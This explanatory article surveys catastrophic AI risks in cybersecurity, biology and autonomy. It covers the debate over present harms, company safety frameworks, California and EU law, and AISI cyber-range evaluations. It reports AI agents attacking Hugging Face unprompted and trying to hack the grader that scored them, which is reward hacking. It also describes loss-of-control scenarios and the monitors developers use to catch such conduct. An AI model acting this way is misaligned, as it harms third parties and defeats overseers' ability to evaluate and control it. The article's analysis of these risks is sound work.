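# Catastrophic AI risks in cyber, biology and autonomy, and whether preparing for them requires work on present harms

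## What the three risks are and how the dispute began

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers, governments and researchers disagree about how to prepare for the catastrophic risks these models might create, and about whether that preparation has to begin with work on present harms. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of mass deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A present harm is one that AI systems already cause.

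Cyber risk is the easiest of the three main catastrophic risks to picture. An attacker could use an AI model to find a flaw in software that hundreds of hospitals or power companies share, and shut them all down on the same day. According to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, US senators have warned that AI may advance faster than government and industry can secure vital services such as hospitals, banks and power supplies.

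In the biological case, a person with some laboratory training but no knowledge of weapons uses a model as a tutor and learns to grow and release a pathogen that he could not have handled using only textbooks and a search engine. The relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available tools. A model that only repeats the textbook gives no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

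Autonomy risk is the risk that an AI system takes harmful actions that nobody directed or authorised, including escaping human control. A small instance occurred in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without being asked to. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, recounts the episode in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The agents also tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance. This is an extreme form of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training or testing by a route its designers did not intend. The episode illustrates the kind of risk but not its scale, since nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

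Developers track risks like these in published documents called safety frameworks. In its framework, a company lists the severe risks it watches for and the capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability) that will trigger stronger safeguards.

Present harms are more familiar. A hiring program marks down applicants from one ethnic group because its training data reflect past recruiters' prejudice. A stranger extracts somebody's private details from a model trained on them. A teenager uses an app to turn a classmate's photograph into a sexual image. Any of these can ruin a life, and biased software can ruin many at once, so present harms should not be thought of as minor. An epidemic or a cyberattack could count as catastrophic and still leave nearly everybody alive, though much of the public argument since 2023 has been about extinction.

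### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

For years, people who worked on AI problems sorted them into "near-term" issues, such as bias and privacy, and "long-term" issues, such as superintelligence. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that these labels combine four separate dimensions, all of them matters of degree. The dimensions are capability (whether the problem comes from today's systems or much more advanced ones), the date of the impact on society, certainty (how well anyone understands the problem, as opposed to guessing at it), and extremity (how large the harm could be).

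Writers switch between dimensions without noticing, sometimes within a single definition. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite a 2017 guide to AI policy careers in which Miles Brundage defines near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only or mainly once AI is much more advanced. These categories can overlap, because a much more advanced system might arrive next year, and its problems would then be both near-term and long-term.

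For example, in 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey of experts, few of whom expected superhuman AI soon, to rebut the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that such a system could threaten humanity's existence. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on the date. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's interpretation, Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and how feasible it was to work on the problem at that time, which a survey about arrival dates could not settle.

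Some classes of problem also fit neither label. Present-day software that decides who gets a loan may entrench an inequality for generations, which makes it a current capability with a long-lasting impact. One of the dangers that Amodei describes in his essay is the opposite case. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, equally misaligned but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. On the four dimensions, the capability is somewhat beyond that of the agents of July 2026, the date is within a year or so, the damage meets the definition of a catastrophe, and the certainty is low, since this is one executive's extrapolation from an incident that did little harm. He may well be wrong about the timing,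 but a cyber risk can plainly be both catastrophic and imminent. Calling such a risk "long-term" gets the date wrong, and calling it "near-term" groups it with biased hiring software, which needs a different response.

The catastrophic risks also differ a good deal in how certain they are. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns against building superintelligence, says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median view in a survey of AI researchers was "something like a 10% chance" that the technology kills everyone if development continues. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* treats such percentages as guesswork that only looks mathematical. That criticism is fair for extinction, which has no track record, but weaker for cyberattacks, because people can at least test what a model can break into.

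Other common names also have problems. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) points out that "near-term" problems such as discrimination will continue for the foreseeable future, and that the word can make the people who work on them sound short-sighted. Using "safety" only for extinction implies that a biased policing tool doesn't threaten the safety of the person it singles out. "Ethics" doesn't distinguish the opposite camp, because concern for future generations is also an ethical position.

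### From the 2023 letters to September 2026

The dispute began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone had set foot there. A year later Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, called such worries a distraction from the technology's "very real problems". By 2018 Seth Baum was writing about how to reconcile "presentists" and "futurists".

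All of that stayed mostly among specialists until 22 March 2023. On that day the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter drew 31,810 signatures, but also sharp criticism from researchers who were also trying to reduce the damage AI does to society. According to Bristow and colleagues, these researchers argued that the signatories gave disproportionate attention to speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing.

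Two months later, on 30 May, hundreds of executives and academics signed a single sentence, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. It holds that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some suspected at once that this was advertising, and the Los Angeles Times raised the suspicion in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023). Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, did not ask anyone to choose between the two kinds of problem, however. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, he listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks that people were already grappling with, and asked governments and industry to confront the threat to human existence "also".

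Some critics thought that "also" was not enough. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, makes a moral objection, which Belshaw reproduces in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She argues that AI systems already put low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people at risk, and that waiting for a threat that also reaches the most privileged person in the world implies that harm to everyone else does not matter until he is at risk too. Other critics complained that existential risk was pulling funders, regulators and students away from current harms. People on the other side disputed that this imbalance existed, and worried that fixing only today's algorithmic harms was like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Bristow and colleagues, who catalogue these grievances, regard the two camps as stereotypes and observe that both sides distrust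 the technology companies and support many of the same policies. The deepest factual disagreement they find is over how likely it is that anyone will ever build an autonomous agent that people cannot control.

In 2023 that question was still about AI systems that did not yet exist. Amodei now writes that a pause made little sense then because the models could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks.

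By September 2026 they were capable of both, and the argument resumed, more intensely. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by their own agents over the summer. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Amodei published his essay, in which he proposed that companies improve their models more slowly and give outside evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Critics responded just as quickly. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that nothing prevented the companies from slowing down by themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". President Trump dismissed fears of rogue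 AI as a hoax, according to Financial Express' *Apocalypse vs acceleration*.

Critics who work on present harms remained dissatisfied. In 2023 they had usually argued that the danger was imaginary, but by 2026 they argued at least as often that the wrong people were writing the rules. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the flaws of language models, says in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that executives market "faulty, unreliable systems" as all-knowing and lobby for self-regulation to escape liability under existing law. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants Amodei's point that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but asks why the industry should police itself when Amodei's own company is winning that race.

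The older suspicion that the warnings are marketing looks weak. Big Technology argues that talk of extinction invites hearings and pauses, which threaten the revenue and stock-market listings that AI labs are counting on. But that does not refute Gebru's charge, since a company can lose sales because of a scare and still gain from regulation it helped design.

KBIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* sorts the participants into at least six factions, including accelerationists, right-wing populists, "safetyists", effective altruists and the AI ethics camp. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders both demanded restrictions on AI at the same Washington conference that month, but they differed over what the restrictions should be.

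### Necessary, useful or best

People who say that work on present harms "prepares" us for catastrophe may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another. They may mean that the work is necessary, so that preparation for catastrophe will fail or fall badly short without it. They may mean only that it is useful, in that some of it lowers catastrophic risk by some amount. The extent to which work on present harms also reduces catastrophic risk is usually called transfer. Or they may mean that it is the best use of the next dollar, engineer or hour of a legislator's time.

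Work on present harms may be necessary for preventing a catastrophe and still not be the best place to add staff. Suppose a developer can hire one more engineer. On the fraud team, she would improve the account monitoring, which catches fraudsters and occasionally someone planning a large cyberattack. Say this lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, while her work on a team devoted to cyber risk would lower it by 3 in 100,000. If only catastrophe counts, fraud work is useful, but she would do more good on the cyber team. Now suppose the cyber team depends entirely on the fraud team's monitoring. Fraud work is then necessary, but she still belongs on the cyber team, because the monitoring already exists and she would only be adding to it.

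The three claims also need different proof. A single government or company that prepared well for catastrophe while neglecting present harms would disprove the claim that work on present harms is necessary. One clear case of that work helping with preparation is enough to show that it is useful. Showing that it is the best use of money requires comparing it with whatever else the money could have bought, and the answer can change as one team becomes fully staffed while the other remains short of people.

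"Best" also depends on the developer's goal. If the developer counts the victims of fraud as well as the victims of a possible catastrophe, assigning the engineer to the fraud team may be best even if none of that work transfers. Findings about transfer would not settle the part of the dispute that Bristow and colleagues trace to different goals. In their account, one camp tends to add up welfare across as many people as possible, including future generations, while the other gives priority to those who carry the heaviest burdens now.

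In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety should cover any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, including both bias and bioterrorism, and that projects should compete on their merits. Even under that definition, a given project on bias may do nothing about bioterrorism, so the definition does not settle the dispute either. Some measures help with both present harms and catastrophic risks. A hospital that can keep treating patients while its computers are down will cope better with an attack by a criminal using ransomware or by a rogue AI agent. Such measures build resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source.

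Advocates of a separate programme argue that cyber, biological and autonomy risks need their own staff, money and rules. They say work on present harms may be worth doing but will not produce the specialised defences these risks require.

Some people argue that work on present harms prepares for larger dangers because it builds the skills, tools and institutions those dangers will require. Some of them go further and say that nobody who fails to deal with present harms can succeed with the larger dangers.

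Others fear crowding out, in which one kind of work reduces the money, staff, attention or political effort available to another. They hold that each task added to address present harms leaves less for preventing catastrophes.

Critics such as Gebru and Whittaker argue the reverse, that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the people AI is hurting now and from the companies responsible.

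## The case for giving catastrophic risks their own programme

People who want a separate programme for catastrophic risks argue that the usual ways of making a technology safer depend on surviving its failures. When hiring software turns out to be biased, its maker can withdraw it, compensate the applicants and test the next version better. Nobody could do that after human extinction, and little of the harm from a pandemic that kills millions could be undone.

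*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) makes the argument with a formula from general risk analysis, in which risk is hazard × exposure × vulnerability, divided by the ability to cope. The owner of a chemical plant can reduce the first three by storing less poisonous chemicals, building further from the town and giving workers protective clothing. If there is a leak, hospitals can treat the injured. If people lost control of a very capable AI system, their ability to cope might be zero, which would make the risk limitless under this formula.

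In the same paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". A system that works with probability p has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Most machines reach a point where the remaining failures are acceptable, but they argue that this is not true of a failure that can happen only once. If the yearly chance of a final catastrophe is constant, cutting it from 1% to 0.1% lengthens the average wait from 100 years to 1,000, and adding another nine lengthens it to 10,000. The benefit of each extra nine therefore does not shrink, although each may be harder to achieve than the last.

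*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) adds that most projects have a worst case that planners can estimate. A bridge collapse, for example, would not kill a billion people. Frontier AI developers have no agreed upper limit on the harm their systems could cause, and some of them talk about human extinction as a possible outcome.

All of this applies in full only to extinction or a permanent loss of control. Cyberattacks have a history, and *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to study past disasters such as NotPetya and the Morris Worm. After an attack that cost hundreds of billions of dollars, engineers would still be there to patch the software and learn from what happened, but the harm would be terrible. OpenAI makes this milder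 case in a footnote to its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which says that past releases teach useful lessons but some new risks may need strong safeguards before anyone has suffered the harm.

Markets and courts also respond mainly to damage that has already happened. Insurers can price car accidents because they have millions of claims to study, but they have none from AI-assisted pandemics. The threat of a lawsuit can make a company careful in advance, but damages beyond what it owns give it no more financial reason to take care, and no AI developer could compensate the families of a million dead. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that AI companies disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to check their claims or establish who is liable. That secrecy also hurts job applicants rejected by AI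 systems, so it is a reason for more disclosure generally, not for a separate programme.

The work also requires specialist knowledge. Somebody who is good at finding bias in loan decisions usually cannot tell whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work. OpenAI relies on specialists to write its biological tests, which cover the making of a weapon from the first idea to its release. In *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), Anthropic describes how staff of the US National Nuclear Security Administration tested its model Claude themselves, in a classified environment, because the important facts about nuclear weapons are secret. Existing AI risk standards do not make up for a lack of such knowledge. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that most of them predate frontier models and cover systems built for particular tasks.

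This is a good argument for specialist teams but a weaker one for a separate organisation, because one organisation can contain several specialist teams, as a hospital can have both a burns unit and a maternity ward.

### An expected-loss example

In an example with invented numbers, a government can fund one of two projects that cost the same. One makes chatbots safer for vulnerable users and will certainly prevent 50 deaths a year. The other strengthens defences against an AI-assisted pandemic that would kill a million people, and cuts the yearly chance of that pandemic by a tenth. If the yearly chance is p without the project, the project prevents an average of 0.1 × p × 1,000,000 = 100,000p deaths a year.

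If p is 1 in 100, the pandemic project prevents 1,000 deaths a year on average, twenty times as many as the chatbot project. If p is 1 in 100,000, it prevents one death a year on average, a fiftieth as many as the chatbot project. The two projects prevent the same number when p is 1 in 2,000, so the planner can choose the pandemic project even if she thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, as long as she puts p above 1 in 2,000.

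Researchers cannot find p by counting past cases, so they ask experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists rated 24 risks over three rounds. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents results from the study. Each expert spread probabilities over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, in ten areas of harm. They expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponisation. A panel like this can show which risks worry informed people most, but it cannot establish whether p is closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

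The "tenth" in the example is also a guess. If the defences cut the chance of a pandemic by only a hundredth, the break-even point rises to 1 in 200.

If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any project that reduces its probability, however slightly, beats every project that does not. The planner also cannot choose between two projects that both reduce it, since both have infinite value. To compare them, she needs a finite loss and a defensible range for the probability of extinction. Experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommended quantifying AI risks wherever modelling allows, as the nuclear and aviation industries do, and using systematic qualitative analysis elsewhere.

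### How a safety framework works

AI companies have mostly avoided estimating p. They test what a model can do, which is easier to establish than how likely somebody is to do it. The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways to set a threshold. One is to use the computing power spent on training, which is simple to measure but a poor guide to danger. Another is to use estimated risk, which is what matters, but nobody can calculate it reliably. Developers can also describe a specific harmful outcome and assess how far a model would help to bring it about. For cyber risk, most have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise between relevance and ease of measurement.

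Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of about 2021) and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI chose three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research.

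Each category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger. In biology, it could meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training to make a known biological or chemical threat. A model at the Critical threshold opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen.

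Next, OpenAI runs automated tests before a release and compares the scores with thresholds it set in advance. If the results are unclear, it can order slower investigations, such as laboratory studies or attempts by specialists to misuse the model. The testers use a version that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might get round the refusals, and they give it the best available tools. OpenAI treats even these results as a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone may later find a way to get more out of it.

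If the model reaches High, OpenAI has to put adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. It might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor users, or give access only to people it trusts. At Critical, the safeguards must also cover development, and OpenAI committed to halting development until it had specified them. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Executives make the decision, and a board committee oversees them.

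OpenAI relies on its own judgement at every step. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it announces the change, judges that the change adds no meaningful risk, and remains more protective than the rival.

In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company paused work on Astra and said it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It also required a new monitoring system for its most capable training runs. The system samples a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text), is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to computing costs. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to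 Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so.

The framework therefore affected what the company built and when. But it had a serious weakness, because safeguards that depend on a capability assessment arrive late whenever the assessment is too low. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, for example, because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 2026, sets out protections for each stage of a model's life, starting with sealed-off test environments during research.

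### Which risks the companies and the laws cover

California and the European Union now expect frontier developers to publish documents of this kind. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage "systemic" risks, and most of the leading companies have signed a voluntary Code of Practice as a way to comply.

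OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to satisfy both. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, the same scale as California's SB 53 and far below the company's own threshold of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53 covers such harm only when it results from expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; from cyberattacks or crimes such as murder or theft that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; or from a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

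The European approach sets no minimum number of deaths. A template for company frameworks from METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defines systemic risks as those that could foreseeably cause large-scale damage to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to public security, or to society as a whole. Its four main categories, which match the Code's, are cyber offence, the kinds of weapons California lists, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

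The companies agree with the laws, and with one another, most closely on cyber risk. In the Frontier Model Forum's comparison from February 2026, Anthropic's threshold is the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks. Google DeepMind's is the ability to help with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional harm. Anthropic has since revised its policy. Anthropic (2026) described version 3.0 as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The version that took effect in July, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for published Risk Reports and external review.

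The laws go further on autonomy than OpenAI's framework does. Both laws treat loss of control as a risk that companies must address. The only autonomy risk OpenAI tracks is self-improvement. It lists long-range autonomy (carrying out something like a cyberattack without human direction) and self-replication as "research categories", which it studies without setting High or Critical thresholds.

The lists differ most on manipulation. The EU Code and, since September 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework include it, while SB 53 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework do not. Meta counts widespread economic damage from fraud and scams among its severe cyber outcomes, so it treats fraud, a present harm, as a frontier risk once the damage is large enough.

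### How OpenAI dropped persuasion and returned to it

OpenAI used to track persuasion as one of four risk categories in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023). The others were cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; and model autonomy. Each had a scale from low to critical. A model scored low on persuasion if its output was about as convincing as a poor article, and medium if it matched typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. At critical, it could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI promised to release only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, so a high persuasion score could, in principle, have stopped a release.

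In April 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its Preparedness Framework and did not make persuasion a research category either. According to the framework, this was because persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm and many of the problems needed solutions across society, such as standards for labelling the origin of AI-generated content. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would deal with the issue through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

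The threshold for severe harm does not fully explain why OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. The 2023 version already defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to "many individuals", but still included persuasion. The 2025 version kept the dollar figure and changed "many individuals" to thousands. More importantly, it added five criteria, one of which requires harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. Persuasion does not easily fit that criterion, because a persuasive model would probably shift opinion gradually and people could argue back. However, OpenAI did not cite that criterion or claim that persuasion was impossible to measure.

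European officials were also undecided at the time. Fortune (2025) reported that some members of the European Parliament were worried about a draft of the Code that made testing for disinformation voluntary.

OpenAI then included harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. This category overlaps with much of what persuasion had covered, including influence operations and election interference. It restored persuasion only partly, because OpenAI sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks in the document and none for manipulation. The company calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. When OpenAI announced the document, it said the Preparedness Framework, which still omits persuasion, remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

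In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a preprint from Future of Being Human, the risk scholar Andrew Maynard uses this history to explain how companies choose their lists. He rewrote the paper from a draft he had developed with Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, one of the four companies whose documents he compares. His dates for the persuasion case and his quotation of the severe-harm definition match OpenAI's documents.

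Maynard argues that a risk must pass four filters to survive in a framework a company writes for itself: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. Persuasion illustrates each filter. A risk that fails may become an "orphan", which nobody in the company has a clear duty to manage.

Measurability is whether testers can score the danger. They can compare a model's essay with a newspaper column, but they cannot reproduce a national election in a laboratory. Severity was OpenAI's stated reason, and a limit set in deaths and dollars does not obviously cover a corrupted election. Auditability is whether outsiders can check that the company did as it promised. They can do so when the company publishes a threshold, but an internal investigation into misuse leaves them much less to inspect. Competitive cost is what a company gives up by acting on the risk. Persuasive writing is useful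 to honest customers, so limiting it could reduce sales.

OpenAI's documents support some of the filters better than others. The criteria explicitly include severity and measurability. Auditability and competitive cost are inferences about motive, and OpenAI's willingness to spend a fifth more on computing for monitoring suggests that it will sometimes accept a high cost for the risks it tracks. Maynard credits regulators in California and Europe with the return of manipulation, but Europe deserves most of the credit because California's SB 53 does not mention it. Google DeepMind's decision also shows that a company can include manipulation in its own framework.

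### Whether the lists follow what is easy to measure

Nuclear and radiological risks are a better example for critics of the lists than persuasion, where OpenAI gave a reason other than difficulty of measurement. In its 2025 framework, the company moved these risks from the tracked categories to the research categories, although a nuclear weapon could plainly cause severe harm. It cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, but also said that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Difficulty of measurement therefore helped to keep a severe risk off the tracked list.

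Long-range autonomy is an even more awkward example. OpenAI did not make it a tracked category because the company's account of how the harm might occur was not yet mature. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, which is close to the company's own description of the category. The framework set no threshold for long-range autonomy, although a model that reached High in any tracked category also needed a report on safeguards against misalignment.

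The problem extends beyond OpenAI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) argues that current methods often rely on selective testing and undocumented assumptions about which risks matter most. Testing a single model also cannot measure competitive dynamics, such as a race between companies, which the expert panel in MIT's study ranked among the most severe risks.

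However, the same panel also put dangerous capabilities and weaponisation at the top, which gives the companies some support because their frameworks mostly cover these risks. Biological and cyber risks are also not especially easy to measure, and companies that mainly wanted convenience could have tracked how often a chatbot uses offensive language instead.

Defenders also reply that a list of risks cannot be used to set priorities unless it has a minimum severity. Nearly every use of AI can hurt someone, and a team responsible for all of these harms would probably spend its time on whichever drew the most complaints, while an unprecedented pandemic would draw none until it began. OpenAI says that it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that it handles many smaller harms elsewhere.

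This is a convincing argument for a severity limit, but it does not justify measuring severity only by deaths and financial losses. The European definition also includes harm to fundamental rights. Nor does the argument justify excluding risks that cannot be measured. Companies could list every risk above the limit, use tests where they have them, and use qualitative analysis where they do not, as the experts at the Oxford meeting recommended.

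Measurement still matters once a risk is on the list, because a company cannot commit to stopping at a threshold it cannot recognise. OpenAI now names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk but has not said how manipulative a model would have to be before the company held it back.

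## How cyber, biological and autonomy risks differ from one another

When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it rated the model Critical in cybersecurity and High in both biology and AI self-improvement. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes these ratings from the system card, the report a developer publishes on a new model's tests and safeguards. The ratings share a scale, but the risks differ in who or what would cause the harm and what they would need besides the model. Defenders also learn at very different speeds whether their defences work, which matters a great deal for the claim that working on today's problems prepares anyone for a catastrophe.

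### Cyberattacks

Attackers usually start by finding a flaw in some software and writing a program, called an exploit, that takes advantage of it. They use the exploit to enter a network, then move from machine to machine until they control the administrators' accounts and can steal the data or shut everything down. Against one company this is an ordinary crime, but it would become a catastrophe if attackers did it to many organisations at once, or kept a power grid down for weeks. The NotPetya malware, which spread around the world in 2017, did about $10 billion in damage by a US government estimate. An attack would have to do about twenty times as much damage to reach even the low end of "hundreds of billions".

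Every stage of a cyberattack happens on a computer, so a model can in principle carry out the whole attack. The attacker may be a criminal who wants money or a government that wants to steal secrets or sabotage systems, and both already use AI. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025 it reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets and got into a few of them. Claude did most of the work, though the passwords it reported finding sometimes did not work. Neither case was close to a catastrophe, and both accounts cover only misuse that the developer caught.

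In September 2026, OpenAI said Astra might cause severe cyber harm either because a malicious user directed it or because the model took harmful actions that nobody authorised. The second route means that cyber and autonomy risks overlap, and that a company has to guard against its own model even before any customer uses it.

Cyber ability is fairly easy to measure, because a test network can run the same software as a real one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

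Each exercise tests one skill, but a real attack needs dozens of steps in the right order. AISI therefore built simulated networks called "cyber ranges". One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. An attack on it takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

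AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed this range, which focuses on the kind of technology that runs industrial equipment. Anthropic had not released a new model between the two versions' tests, so an assessment can go out of date while the model's name stays the same.

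The test networks were easy targets because AISI gave the models access at the start, nobody was defending the networks, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but AISI could not say how well it would do against good defences.

Results from a harder range called Zero Energy have since answered part of that question. The range simulates a company doing sensitive research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines, and AISI did not deliberately build in a route through it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took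 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

The result has several caveats. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' security features. No security team was watching, the network was small, and a mistake in its router let the models reach protected services without first breaking through the outer machines. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British companies' networks on their own. That would be enough for a wave of expensive crimes. Whether it could cause a catastrophe depends on how many organisations an attacker could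 hit at once and how quickly they would recover, which AISI's ranges don't measure.

OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra in September rests on similar evidence. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI set this threshold and judged the result itself, but an outside tester also saw a large jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

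Developers try to keep attackers from using such abilities by training models to refuse and by running classifiers, programs that check conversations for signs of misuse. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some developers also sell the same model in two forms. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocks high-risk security work such as writing exploits, but organisations can apply for verification to use the more permissive Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

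None of this works for open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Restricting access gives defenders some months to prepare, and after that they have to rely on the security of their own networks. Among other measures, Haigh recommends fixing flaws within hours, disconnecting systems that do not need the internet and keeping tested backups. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he acknowledges that this advice is old but says it is now more urgent.

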